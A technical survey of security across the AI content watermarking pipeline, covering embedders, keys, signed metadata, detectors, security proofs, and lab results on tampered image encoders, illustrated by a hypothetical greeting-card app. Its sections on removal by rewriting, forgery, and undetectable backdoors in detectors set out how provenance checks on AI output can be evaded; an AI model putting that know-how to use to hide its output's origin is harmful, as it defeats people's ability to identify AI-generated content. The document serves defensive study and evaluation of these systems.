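# Security obligations across the deployment pipeline for AI content watermarking

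## How AI content is marked and checked, stage by stage

A digital watermark is a signal embedded in a text, image, sound recording or video that people do not notice but that matching software, called a detector, can find. Companies that run generative AI systems use watermarks so that others can recognise the output after it leaves the company's servers. Many also attach signed metadata, a record of a file's origin protected by a digital signature. Both practices are common. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has marked over ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark. Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output.

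A watermark detector looks only for a signal that the AI company planted in its output. This differs from software that guesses, from style or small flaws, whether a machine made something. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that guessing software works against the AI company, which wants its output to resemble human work. Watermarking is a collaboration, and looking for a planted signal usually makes the detector's errors easier to control. But the result also depends on everyone who takes part, and different firms often supply the parts of the system.

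Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe watermarking as a supply chain in which each processing step feeds the next and the watermark enters at one of them. They count the places where an attacker could interfere. Each step after the watermark enters has three (its inputs, its workings and its output), and the software for embedding and reading the watermark adds one each, so *n* later steps give 3*n* + 2. If an image model takes 50 steps to remove noise and one more to produce pixels, a watermark placed at the very start has 155 such places. That figure is partly inflated, since all 50 steps run on the same network, but it also misses some places because it has no separate entry for secret keys, signing certificates or the companies that host and forward files. The term "deployment pipeline" here covers all of these, from obtaining the model to checking a file found online.

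As a hypothetical example, a small company sells a greeting-card app. A customer types "a fox in the snow" and gets a picture. The app maker trained nothing itself. It runs an image model that another firm developed, then passes each finished picture through an embedder, the component that adds the watermark. It bought the embedder from a third firm, the watermark supplier, which also hosts the detector as an online service. The app maker, a newspaper or a social media platform can send pictures to the detector.

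### Obtaining the model and its parts

Susser and colleagues distinguish the firm that develops a model from the firm that offers it to users. OpenAI does both. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to users when it builds them into its own products. The app maker also offers a model that another firm developed, but has far fewer staff than Microsoft. It chooses which copy of the model to download and from where, while the developer decides what the files contain.

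An image model arrives as several neural networks plus the software libraries that run them. The embedder, which adds the watermark, is one more file, and an altered copy could leave pictures unmarked or mark them with the wrong identifier. Because a good watermark is invisible, only running the pictures through the detector would reveal the problem. Even that might fail if the alteration were a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that ordinary tests do not trigger. For example, the embedder might mark every test picture correctly and skip others.

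### Holding the keys

Most watermarks depend on a key, a secret value that determines the pattern. In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) follow the old cryptographic principle that the method may be public as long as only trusted parties know the key. They also separate the key from the message, which is the information the watermark carries, such as a model or customer number. Some watermarks carry no message and can only be present or absent.

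In the greeting-card case, the watermark supplier might keep the key on its own servers, or the app maker might store it with a cloud company. If the key leaks, outsiders can put genuine-looking watermarks on pictures the app never made. They may also be able to strip the watermark from pictures it did make. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) cites this second danger as a reason against sharing detection keys widely. If somebody changes the key used for embedding but not the one used for detection, the detector cannot find the watermark on new cards. If the key is lost, the detector cannot find the watermark on any card already in circulation.

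These risks are hard to contain because detection normally needs the same secret as embedding, so anyone who can check for a watermark can usually also forge one. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note that some schemes avoid this with a public key that lets anyone check but not forge. They also point out that an operator could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by trying the keys in turn, even though the text itself would contain no name or number. Outsiders cannot rule this out. Anthropic has stated that the watermark in text from its Claude models does not identify any user or organisation, but confirming that would take an audit of Anthropic's keys.

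### Generating and embedding: a network that alters finished pixels

The embedder in the greeting-card app starts work when the image model has finished. It is a separate neural network that changes the pixels of the completed picture very slightly. SynthID-Image works in this way. Gowal and colleagues trained embedder and detector as a pair: the embedder marks an image, the training software applies a random everyday change such as a crop or compression, and the detector has to tell the result from an unmarked image after the same kind of treatment. For an image *x*, an embedder *f*, a detector *g* and a random change *τ*, training looks for the pair that minimises the average of

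ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, with +1 for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked", and *d* measures the visible difference between the original and the marked picture. A higher limit ε would make the watermark sturdier but more visible. The SynthID version Google offers to partners also carries a 136-bit message, which leaves ample room to tell customers and models apart.

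Google chose this design largely for practical reasons. The embedder works without information about the image model, so one watermark can cover all of the company's present and future models, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing any of them. This separation is also a weak point for the app maker, because the image model can run without the embedder. If a software update drops the step that calls the embedder, the images will look as good as before but carry no watermark.

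### A pattern in the starting noise

Another method adds the watermark before the image exists. It applies to latent diffusion models, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion. These models work mostly on the latent representation, a small grid of numbers that represents the image in compressed form. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion uses 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 colour values. Generation begins with a grid of random noise. A neural network, guided by the user's prompt, removes a little of the noise at each step until the grid represents a clean image. Another network, the image decoder, then turns the grid into pixels.

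The starting noise influences the whole picture, so a pattern in the noise leaves traces throughout the result. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) repeats a 256-bit message 64 times to fill the grid of noise, with one bit per number. It then scrambles the copies with a key, so that the bits look like coin flips, and uses each bit to set whether a number is positive or negative. Ordinary noise is also positive half the time and negative half the time. Without the key, and as long as the cipher is unbroken, nobody can tell a marked grid from an unmarked one in any practical amount of time, so the watermark doesn't reduce image quality. The "embedder" here is only a piece of code that fills the grid, and whoever runs the model controls it. If they replace it with an ordinary random number generator, the pictures look just as good but have no watermark.

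To check a picture, the detector must work back from the pixels to the original noise. Another network, the image encoder, first turns the pixels back into a grid. The software then runs the noise-removal steps in reverse to estimate the starting grid, reads the plus and minus signs, unscrambles them with the key and takes a majority vote among the copies.

Detecting this kind of watermark requires the image encoder, which text-to-image generation never uses. Generation needs only the decoder and the network that removes noise. Suppose the app maker had chosen such a watermark and somebody had damaged or replaced the image encoder in the detector's copy of the model. Every card would still look right and carry its watermark, so staff who tested the app by making pictures would notice nothing, but the detector would report marked cards as unmarked.

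The person checking can only estimate the original noise, even when every part of the system works correctly, partly because they rarely know the prompt and have to leave it blank. Cloudflare's *An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025) describes a test that compared the original noise with the estimate for 1,000 prompts. On average, 82% of the signs agreed, and at least 75% agreed in nine cases out of ten; guessing would give 50%. At 82%, a vote among 64 copies would get almost every bit right if the errors were independent. Any later compression or editing reduces that margin.

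*Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier watermark of this type became much less reliable when the setting for how strongly the prompt steers the picture differed between generation and checking. Many apps let users adjust that setting, and the detector has no record of their choice. The paper also addresses a problem with the original Gaussian Shading, which needs a new key for every image, so the app maker must store a key for every card it has ever produced. The revised method uses one fixed key and hides a random seed in part of the grid, and the detector can use that seed to rebuild the rest.

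### Key-guided word choice in text

A watermark can be added to text while a language model is generating it, since text has no pixels or noise grid to alter. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed for Google's Gemini, changes how the software makes that draw (*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024). Claude uses a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

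The software combines the watermark key with the last four tokens to make a seed. From the seed it computes several scores of 0 or 1 for each candidate token. These scores look random to anyone without the key. It then draws a handful of candidates according to the model's own probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament. Say the text so far reads "The weather today was cold and", and the tournament has two rounds. Four draws produce "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "wet". In the first round "overcast" and "wet" score 1 and "grey" scores 0, so each beats a "grey". In the second round "overcast" scores 1 and "wet" scores 0, so "overcast" goes into the text. "Grey" might have won if the preceding words had been different. A strange word rarely wins because it is rarely drawn. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds in their experiments.

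The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model. It recomputes the scores *g* for every token and takes their mean over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

Score(x) = (1 / mT) · Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ),

where *rₜ* is the seed at token *t*. In text from elsewhere the zeros and ones should roughly balance. In watermarked text the winners pull the mean upwards, and the longer the passage, the clearer the difference. The method has nothing to work with where the model has no real choice. After "2 + 2 =" the next token is 4 with or without a key, and computer code is full of such places.

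Whoever runs the model controls the sampling software, and small changes to it can accidentally weaken the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older Claude models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. The platform also affects which marks appear. Text from supported Claude models carries the watermark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, but signed metadata appears only on platforms that offer Claude's tools for creating files.

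### Signing the metadata

Before the fox card leaves the server, the app maker can attach signed metadata. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. Under *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, the software collects statements about the file, called assertions, such as how it was created and who edited it. It then combines them into a "claim" and signs it with the signer's credential.

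Readers can rely on a signature only as far as they can trust that the credential belongs to the signer. Certificate authorities issue these credentials and vouch for who holds them. C2PA (2025) keeps a Trust List of authorities that meet its requirements, and a similar list of services that certify the time of signing. The app maker, or a service it hires, holds the signing key. A thief who obtains the key can attach false records that pass every check. Faulty software on the app maker's side can accidentally do the same by signing a statement that was already wrong. A signature shows that the record has not changed since a particular party signed it, but the reader still has to trust that party. Susser and colleagues therefore go a little far when they describe the signature as assurance that the metadata is accurate.

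Susser and colleagues are more convincing when they call watermarks and signatures functional opposites. A signature should become invalid when anyone alters the content it covers, whereas a watermark should survive a fair amount of alteration. Checking a signature gives a definite yes or no, while watermark detection relies on statistical evidence. Metadata is stored alongside the content, so it is easily removed. Anthropic names format conversion, re-saving and screenshots as ways files lose it. Readers can infer very little from a missing record unless nearly all files, including camera photographs, normally carry one. Watermarks and signed metadata can also work together. In what C2PA calls a soft binding, a watermark left in the picture is used to find the signed record after someone has stripped it.

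### Distribution

The customer posts the card on a social network, a friend forwards it through a messaging app, and a website picks it up. Each of these services may resize or compress the picture, and none has a contract with the app maker. Signed metadata survives only if every service preserves it. Cloudflare's image service, for example, can keep the metadata intact and add a link to the chain of signatures when it compresses a picture, but Cloudflare's customers have to opt in. A watermark can survive without any special handling, as long as enough of the picture remains intact. A watermark in text tends to survive this stage because copying and pasting keeps every word.

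### Detecting, and how often detectors err

The detector's operator makes decisions that affect every result. Gowal and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. A company can keep the embedder and detector to itself, offer them to other firms as a service, or publish them. Each more open arrangement gives outsiders more to study. In the greeting-card case, the watermark supplier runs the detector as a service and decides who may use it. Anthropic also currently limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to selected business customers. An open detector helps people who want to remove a watermark, which is a security reason to restrict access. However, Nemecek and colleagues object that restricting access leaves someone who disputes a result with no recourse except the company that produced it.

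The operator's work grows as watermarks age. The watermark supplier can improve its detector at any time, but it cannot recall cards that already carry the old watermark. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat the embedder as the part that fixes the version. Any flaws in the embedder remain in the cards it has already marked, and the detector has to keep recognising every version ever released.

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. These are the true positive rate, which is the share of marked items it recognises, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags. Suppose the watermark supplier tests its detector on 1,000 marked cards and 10,000 unmarked photographs, and the detector flags 970 of the cards and 10 of the photographs. Its true positive rate is 97% and its false positive rate is 0.1%.

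The share of a detector's flags that are false depends on how many of the pictures it checks are watermarked. If a platform checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 carry the watermark, a detector that catches 97% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones will produce 9,700 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about one flag in eleven is false. With a false positive rate of 1%, there would be 9,900 false flags, more than the correct ones. The operator controls the balance between false flags and missed watermarks by choosing a threshold, the score above which a picture counts as marked. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more watermarks. An intruder who raised it far enough could make every picture pass as unmarked without altering any of them.

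Published detection rates vary widely with the kind of content. Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs after 30 kinds of everyday change. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it recognised 99.98% of marked images when the strength of the changes varied at random and 99.72% at the most severe settings, where rival systems recognised between about 54% and 83%. Google ran this comparison itself, and it covered ordinary changes, not deliberate attacks. Detection rates for text are much lower. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code it did little better than chance. The detector used the simple mean described above, and a trained one might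 do better. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can say how the deployed systems compare, because neither company has disclosed how it calibrates its detector.

### Four kinds of failure

When a detector gives a wrong result for the fox card, the most innocent explanation is that ordinary handling accidentally damaged the watermark. Someone may have cropped the card, or a messaging app may have compressed it to a fraction of its size, leaving the signal below the detection threshold.

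In a removal attack, someone deliberately makes a marked picture pass as unmarked while keeping it good enough to use. Cao and colleagues discuss both removal and everyday changes under robustness, a watermark's capacity to survive change, and the defences overlap. But an attacker can look for the weakest spot, while a messaging app compresses every picture in much the same way. A high score against everyday changes is therefore poor evidence that a watermark resists removal.

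Forgery produces the opposite error, a picture that carries a watermark its supposed source never applied. The victim may be the app maker, blamed for an offensive image its app did not produce, or a photographer whose genuine picture others dismiss as AI-made. Robustness does not prevent forgery and can make the harm worse, because a robust false watermark is as hard to remove as a robust true one. Cao and colleagues classify forgery under security, which requires that only authorised parties can embed and verify watermarks.

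In all these cases, a person or process acts on an individual picture. A compromised pipeline can cause failures without anyone altering a picture, because the fault lies in a component, such as a tampered embedder, a copied key or a replaced image encoder. One such fault can affect thousands of cards at once. A stolen key makes the watermark easy to forge, and a faulty embedder has the same effect as removing it. Published error rates don't reflect this risk, because the people who measured them used components they knew to be intact. The app maker doesn't know whether its components are intact, because it sends its pictures to a server it has never inspected.

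## What security proofs guarantee and what they assume

A security proof can cover every attack of a given class, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a laboratory test covers only the changes somebody thought to try. Cryptographers have published such proofs for several watermarks. Each proof shows that, if certain assumptions hold, an adversary with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of achieving a particular goal. One assumption, usually unstated, is that the software on the app maker's and the watermark supplier's machines is the software the cryptographers analysed.

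### Five properties and the adversaries they cover

A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell marked output from the model's ordinary output. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, prove this for text even when the adversary collects a very large number of outputs. *Reject and Report* (2026) proves it for images when the adversary chooses each prompt after studying the earlier pictures. Undetectability also implies that no efficient measure of quality can find a difference between marked and ordinary output, since such a measure could be used to detect the watermark. The guarantee holds against customers and outsiders, but not against anyone who has the key.

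Robustness also has an exact form. For a message *m*, a marked string *x* and a change *E*, Christ and Gunn require

Pr[Decode(E(x)) = m] ≥ 1 − negl(λ),

where λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. How much this is worth depends on which changes *E* may include. Christ and Gunn's main construction allows any change that flips at most a fixed share of the bits, below one half, as long as the change does not depend on the key. A person who can send pictures to the detector and see its answers is more dangerous, since each answer may reveal something about the key. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that resisting this person takes a stronger kind of code, and *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) takes up the same threat for image models. The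 watermark supplier in the greeting-card case runs exactly such a service.

Soundness means that the detector does not attribute unrelated content to the model. In Christ and Gunn's definition, for any fixed string, the decoder finds no watermark under all but a negligible share of random keys. This protects a photographer whose picture has nothing to do with the model, but it does not stop a forger, who can study watermarked content before making a fake.

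*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) sets out a version of unforgeability in which the adversary has the public detection key and may ask the operator to mark any number of images. The adversary wins by producing an image that the detector accepts and that is not an allowed variation of any image the operator marked.

Confidentiality concerns the message inside the watermark, such as a customer number. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it through a game. The adversary picks two messages, receives a marked string that carries one of them, and guesses which. The watermark is confidential if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than a coin flip. Gaussian Shading, the starting-noise watermark described earlier, fails this test if the operator reuses a key, because the same message then always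 produces the same pattern of signs.

In all five definitions, the adversary is someone outside the pipeline, either a customer, a forger or a stranger with an image. No definition gives the adversary control of the embedder, the image encoder or the detector.

### What the Gaussian Shading proof covers

Gaussian Shading encrypts 64 copies of each message bit with the ChaCha20 cipher, hides them in the signs of the starting noise, and recovers the bit by majority vote. Yang and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the marked pictures from the model's ordinary output if ChaCha20 is secure. Anyone can run the computation that turns bits into noise and noise into a picture, so a test that detected marked pictures could also reveal whether a string of bits came from ChaCha20 or from true randomness. That would break ChaCha20, which cryptographers have good reason to think nobody can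 do. The guarantee also depends on the operator managing the keys properly.

The proof stops there. Yang and colleagues support robustness with experiments, and a short calculation shows why the results are good. Assume that compression and imperfect estimation leave each sign wrong with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of the 64 copies are wrong is

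P(X ≥ k) = Σᵢ C(64, i) · 0.3ⁱ · 0.7⁶⁴⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 64.

The software reads a tie as 0, so a message bit of 1 is lost when 32 or more copies are wrong (a probability of 0.063%), and a 0 is lost when 33 or more are wrong (0.025%). On average, the vote decodes 0.044% of bits incorrectly, or about one in 2,300, and the 256-bit message is recovered without error in about 89% of pictures. Without the repetition, about 77 of the 256 bits would be wrong. The error rate rises quickly as more signs are wrong, reaching about 5% of bits when 40% of signs are wrong. This fits Yang and colleagues' tests, in which the watermark stayed readable as long as fewer than 40% of the signs were wrong.

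This guarantee depends on errors affecting the copies of each bit independently. If someone replaces the detector's image encoder with one that ignores the picture and always returns the same grid, the signs match the original noise only by chance. Each copy of a bit then has an even chance of being right, and so does the majority of 64 copies, so about 128 of the 256 bits will match the expected message. A detector set to accept one unmarked picture in a million needs about 167 matches, so it reports every card as unmarked. Using a thousand copies of each bit would not help. If the replacement encoder instead reversed every sign, all 64 copies would give the wrong value.

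Much milder faults also do damage. If all 64 copies of a bit are wrong together 30% of the time, the vote is also wrong 30% of the time, nearly 700 times as often as when errors are independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors in any two copies makes 64 copies worth only about nine independent ones and raises the chance of a wrong bit to roughly 10%. The undetectability proof still holds in all these cases because marked content looks like unmarked content, but even the people who hold the key can't find the watermark.

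Yang and colleagues also assume that the operator keeps the model private. They acknowledge that someone with a copy could put an innocent customer's mark on a harmful picture. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion, whose files anyone can download, so an app maker who used that model would not meet this assumption.

### Codes that look random

Repetition is a crude way to correct errors, and Gaussian Shading needs a separate cipher to hide it. Christ and Gunn designed codes that correct errors and look random at the same time, which they call pseudorandom error-correcting codes. The main construction uses a secret list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in a string and requires an even number of 1s among them. The encoder produces strings that pass all the checks, then flips some bits at random. Anyone with the list can count the failures: an unrelated string fails about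 half the checks, and a marked string fails noticeably fewer. Without the list, marked strings look like noise, assuming that a well-studied problem called learning parity with noise is hard. (It amounts to solving a large set of equations when some of the answers are wrong.)

The number of positions in each check, *t*, sets up a conflict between robustness and secrecy. If a share *p* of the bits is wrong, a check fails with probability

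½ − ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

When 18% of bits are wrong, checks on three positions fail 37% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Checks on ten positions fail 49.4% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance. But short checks are easy to guess, because a grid of 16,384 numbers has only about 730 billion possible three-position checks, few enough for a computer to search. Christ and Gunn address this tradeoff by letting *t*, the number of positions per check, grow slowly with the length of the string. That works for strings that are long enough, but their theorem does not establish that a particular grid is long enough.

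For Stable Diffusion, the code may not be able to be both secure and reliable. Cloudflare could make it tolerate 33% wrong bits, but only by using checks so short that the output was not strongly pseudorandom. With plausibly secure settings, Cloudflare found no version that tolerated more than 5%. Its estimate of the starting noise got 18% of the signs wrong on average, so the secure version could not have read most pictures even before anyone edited them. An estimation method that needs more computation gives better results. Wang and colleagues point to research that recovered part of the secret key at practical settings. They propose returning to two separate components, a cipher-like function that hides the message and an ordinary code that corrects the errors. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, this design detected marked images more accurately than three rivals under all 56 kinds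 of change they tried, with a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

All these codes depend on the image encoder as much as Gaussian Shading does. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* states that the method works if the error in the recovered randomness stays within what the code can tolerate. Wang and colleagues model errors as independent flips, as the calculation above does. Christ and Gunn allow any pattern of errors up to the permitted share, provided the pattern does not depend on the key. A faulty encoder can cause more errors than the code tolerates. A tampered detection library is worse because it handles the key and can introduce errors that depend on it.

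This condition is easy to overlook. In an earlier version of their paper, Christ and Gunn missed that changes to one block of a long text could depend on the codewords in previous blocks, which made their robustness claim incorrect. They repaired the proof by adding a random mask to each codeword.

### Rewriting can remove any quality-preserving watermark

Christ and Gunn limit how much the adversary may change. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, drop that limit and ask only that the result be as good as the original. They call a watermark strong if it survives every such attempt, and they prove that no strong watermark exists under these conditions:

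- The adversary can judge whether a new answer to the prompt is at least as good as the marked one.
- The adversary can produce random rewrites, each of which keeps the quality with a probability of at least ε_pert.
- A chain of such rewrites can lead from any good answer to any other, without getting locked into a regular cycle.
- The detector's false positive rate is at most ε_pos.

The adversary then succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, without needing the key or any knowledge of the method. With a false positive rate of 10%, the probability is about 45%. The factor of one half appears because Zhang and colleagues impose the third condition only on answers of at least median quality, as *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) also points out. If the condition holds for poorer answers too, the probability approaches 1 − ε_pos.

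The argument shows that a watermark's soundness limits its robustness. After enough rewriting, the text no longer depends on the key, so the detector flags it only as often as it flags unrelated text. A designer could make the detector catch more of this rewritten text only by accepting more false accusations. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues also removed the watermarks of three text methods and two image methods, with a slight loss of quality as judged by GPT-4.

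The number of rewrites needed to remove a watermark grows in proportion to the time the chain takes to become independent of its starting point, and the proof does not give that time for real essays or photographs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the content stays the same. The adversary ends up with another answer of equal quality, which suits a student who needs any good essay but not someone who wants to pass off one particular fake photograph. Zhang and colleagues see continuing uses for weaker watermarks, such as keeping AI output out of training data. For the greeting-card app, the theorem means that even perfect components would not stop a determined and well-equipped remover. The components still need to be secured, because a broken encoder hides every card from detection at once, without any rewriting.

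### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest firm that trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for a client and keeps a backdoor key. With the key, the firm can alter any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. A watermark detector that labels content "marked" or "unmarked" is a classifier.

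What the proofs guarantee depends on how much the client can inspect. If the client has only black-box access, meaning it can only submit inputs and read the answers, the firm can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient test will find even one input on which the honest and altered versions differ. The proof uses digital signatures. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the proof needs only the assumption that some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, which is the weakest common assumption in cryptography.

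If the client also has the training data and every number in the model (white-box access), the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. In these cases, the firm follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices and about finding hidden structure in noisy data are hard to solve. The backdoor closely resembles an undetectable watermark, since both involve hiding a pattern that only a key reveals.

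Later work identifies limits on applying these results to ordinary image models. The black-box construction leaves its signature check exposed in the model's parameters, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the check as easy to find by inspection. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the white-box proof applies only to single-layer networks whose parameters come from a known random distribution, which is not true of pre-trained models. Other researchers have extended the proof to larger networks with a technique for making programs unreadable, but this technique remains impractical and would require even honest models to contain unreadable parts.

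The theorems therefore do not show that any real detector has a backdoor, or that a careful inspector would miss one. They also do not directly cover an image encoder, which returns a grid of numbers instead of a category. But the app maker can reach the supplier's detector only through an online service, which is the black-box case, so correct answers cannot rule out a backdoor no matter how many test cards it sends.

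Goldwasser and colleagues consider several remedies that do not rely on finding the backdoor. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers the client supplied, but this helps only a client who already knows which procedure to ask for. Further training by the client can leave a signature-based backdoor in place. Adding random noise to every input can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows roughly how large the input alterations that trigger it are.

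### Secret, public and access-controlled detection

Testing from outside has limits, so it matters who can run the detector and what they need to hold to run it. The three main designs distribute trust differently.

| Design | What others trust the operator to do | What the operator trusts the checker to do | Additional component that must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Report results truthfully and never mark outside content | Nothing if the operator runs the check; not to forge or leak if the checker holds the key | None |
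| Public key | Keep the signing key secret and sign only its own output | Nothing | For images, a network that computes fingerprints |
| Access-controlled keys | Guard the master key and issue keys with the right scope | Use the key properly within its scope | A classifier that labels each output |

When a watermark's key is secret, an outsider needs the operator's cooperation to check a picture, as Yang and colleagues concede for Gaussian Shading. Operators can make forgery harder while keeping their keys secret. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes that the operator mark each output with one of several secret keys, chosen at random, and accept content only if exactly one key gives a significant result. A forger who learns from a collection of marked samples tends to reproduce traces of several keys, which would fail this test.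 The method is a practical safeguard for existing watermarks and does not change their robustness.

Public detection lets anyone check a text without asking the operator. Christ and Gunn embed a digital signature of the text so far, which only the operator can produce but anyone can verify with a public key. They deliberately made this public check fragile. If it tolerated edits, somebody could change a few words of a harmless text from the model to make it offensive, and it would still be traced to the operator. A separate secret detector does tolerate edits, so users can choose between finding edited text and attributing exact text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) reports that in its own signature-based design, a whole signature takes up many tokens and an unrestricted adversary can easily destroy it.

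More recent designs are meant to combine public checking with tolerance for edits. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) proves undetectability, robustness and unforgeability together for text. Each block contains a signature of the previous block, and the signature still verifies after small changes. For images, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* describes a scheme that signs a numerical fingerprint of the picture. The scheme is secure only if nobody can forge the signature or find two different pictures with matching fingerprints. Cryptographers have decades of experience with signatures, but the fingerprint has to tolerate ordinary edits and still resist deliberate collisions. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) concludes from this line of work that such watermarks are possible in principle but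 will not be practical until fingerprints become sturdier.

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) combines a statistical detector with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secrets involved. A forged image might fool the detector, but it would lack a valid proof that the watermark was embedded. The method resisted the forgery and removal attacks that Ko and Kim tried on two image models.

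Access-controlled detection lies between the secret and public designs. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, a classifier gives each output a label, such as its subject area, and each detection key works only for certain labels. The paper's example is a conference that gives each area chair a key for submissions in that chair's field. Marked text from other fields looks unmarked to that chair, so a leaked key exposes only one field. The chair can still misuse the key within the field, and the soundness proof covers only people whose keys are for other labels. The scheme also needs the classifier to give the same label before and after small edits. If somebody tampers with the classifier, a key may fail to detect marked text that it should cover.

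Public detection also helps when components may be compromised, because two people can obtain the detector separately, run it on the same picture and compare the results. If detection requires a secret key, only key holders can make that comparison, so an app maker without the key who suspects the watermark supplier's detector has to ask the supplier to check it.

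## Laboratory tests of components and detectors

Even an inspector with access to the watermark supplier's detector could miss a fault. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* that a tampered image encoder can pass ordinary tests while letting images the attacker chooses escape detection. Detectors for starting-noise watermarks need this encoder, but detectors for watermarks like SynthID-Image, which a separate embedder adds to finished pixels, do not.

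### What an auditor with full access could find

The auditor in this experiment is a trusted third party, such as a model-hosting site or a regulator. It can read every model parameter and knows exactly how the watermark works, but it does not know what triggers the hidden behaviour.

Liu and colleagues used three freely downloadable image models and three starting-noise watermarks: Gaussian Shading, the older Tree-Ring, and PRCMark, which uses the pseudorandom codes described earlier. For each combination, they generated marked pictures from 1,000 prompts and ran the detector with the original encoder and then with the tampered one. The table gives the percentage of ordinary marked pictures that the detector recognised, listing the result for the original encoder first.

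| Image model | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading | PRCMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.8 → 93.5 | 95.9 → 98.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 98.1 → 90.1 | 98.6 → 87.0 | 94.0 → 86.4 |
| FLUX.1 | 94.5 → 94.0 | 99.8 → 100 | 99.7 → 99.6 |

The false positive rate never exceeded 0.3% with either encoder. An auditor with an untampered copy would have noticed the change on Stable Diffusion XL, because a fall of 8 to 12 points over 1,000 pictures is far too large to be chance. But a dishonest supplier that trained its own encoder would not provide a clean copy for comparison, and 87% looks normal on its own. On the other two models, the difference was at most 3.3 points, and the tampered encoder did slightly better in two cases.

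Liu and colleagues then tried seventeen defences, but seven of these were not audits and only changed the picture before it reached the detector, for instance by compressing it or by posting it on a social network and downloading it again. After each of these seven, at least 99 of 100 chosen images still escaped detection.

Six defences try to repair the encoder. Three remove parts of the network that look suspicious or inactive, which damaged ordinary detection before it had much effect on the backdoor. The other three retrain the encoder, here on 8,000 clean pictures over ten rounds. Two of these left the backdoor largely working, and the third ruined ordinary detection for all three watermarks.

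Three more defences look for statistical traces. The first sorted 1,000 pictures, half chosen and half ordinary, into two groups and was right 50% to 53% of the time, about as good as guessing. The second flagged ordinary pictures as readily as chosen ones. For the third, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 clean and 100 tampered encoders, then tested it on 20 new ones of each kind. It labelled all 40 as clean. This is weak evidence that the tampering leaves no trace, because a classifier that always gives the same answer may have learned nothing.

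The most useful defence was to check images with a different encoder. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Liu and colleagues replaced the tampered encoder with one that had the same design but different parameters. This cut the share of chosen images that escaped detection from between 86% and 100% to between 29.5% and 35.2%, depending on the watermark. Normal detection stayed between 94.2% and 100%. When the attacker prepared for a swap, the share that escaped rose to between 55% and 62%, so they call the method a meaningful mitigation but not a complete solution.

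An auditor would learn more by running both encoders than by replacing one with the other. Before the attacker adapted, at least half of the chosen images must have escaped detection with the tampered encoder but not with the second one, and that kind of disagreement points to a fault. But the auditor would have to test one of the chosen images, and random testing is very unlikely to produce one. The auditor would also need a second compatible encoder. Stable Diffusion has one because its files are public, but if a model is private, the firm that owns it may be the only possible source.

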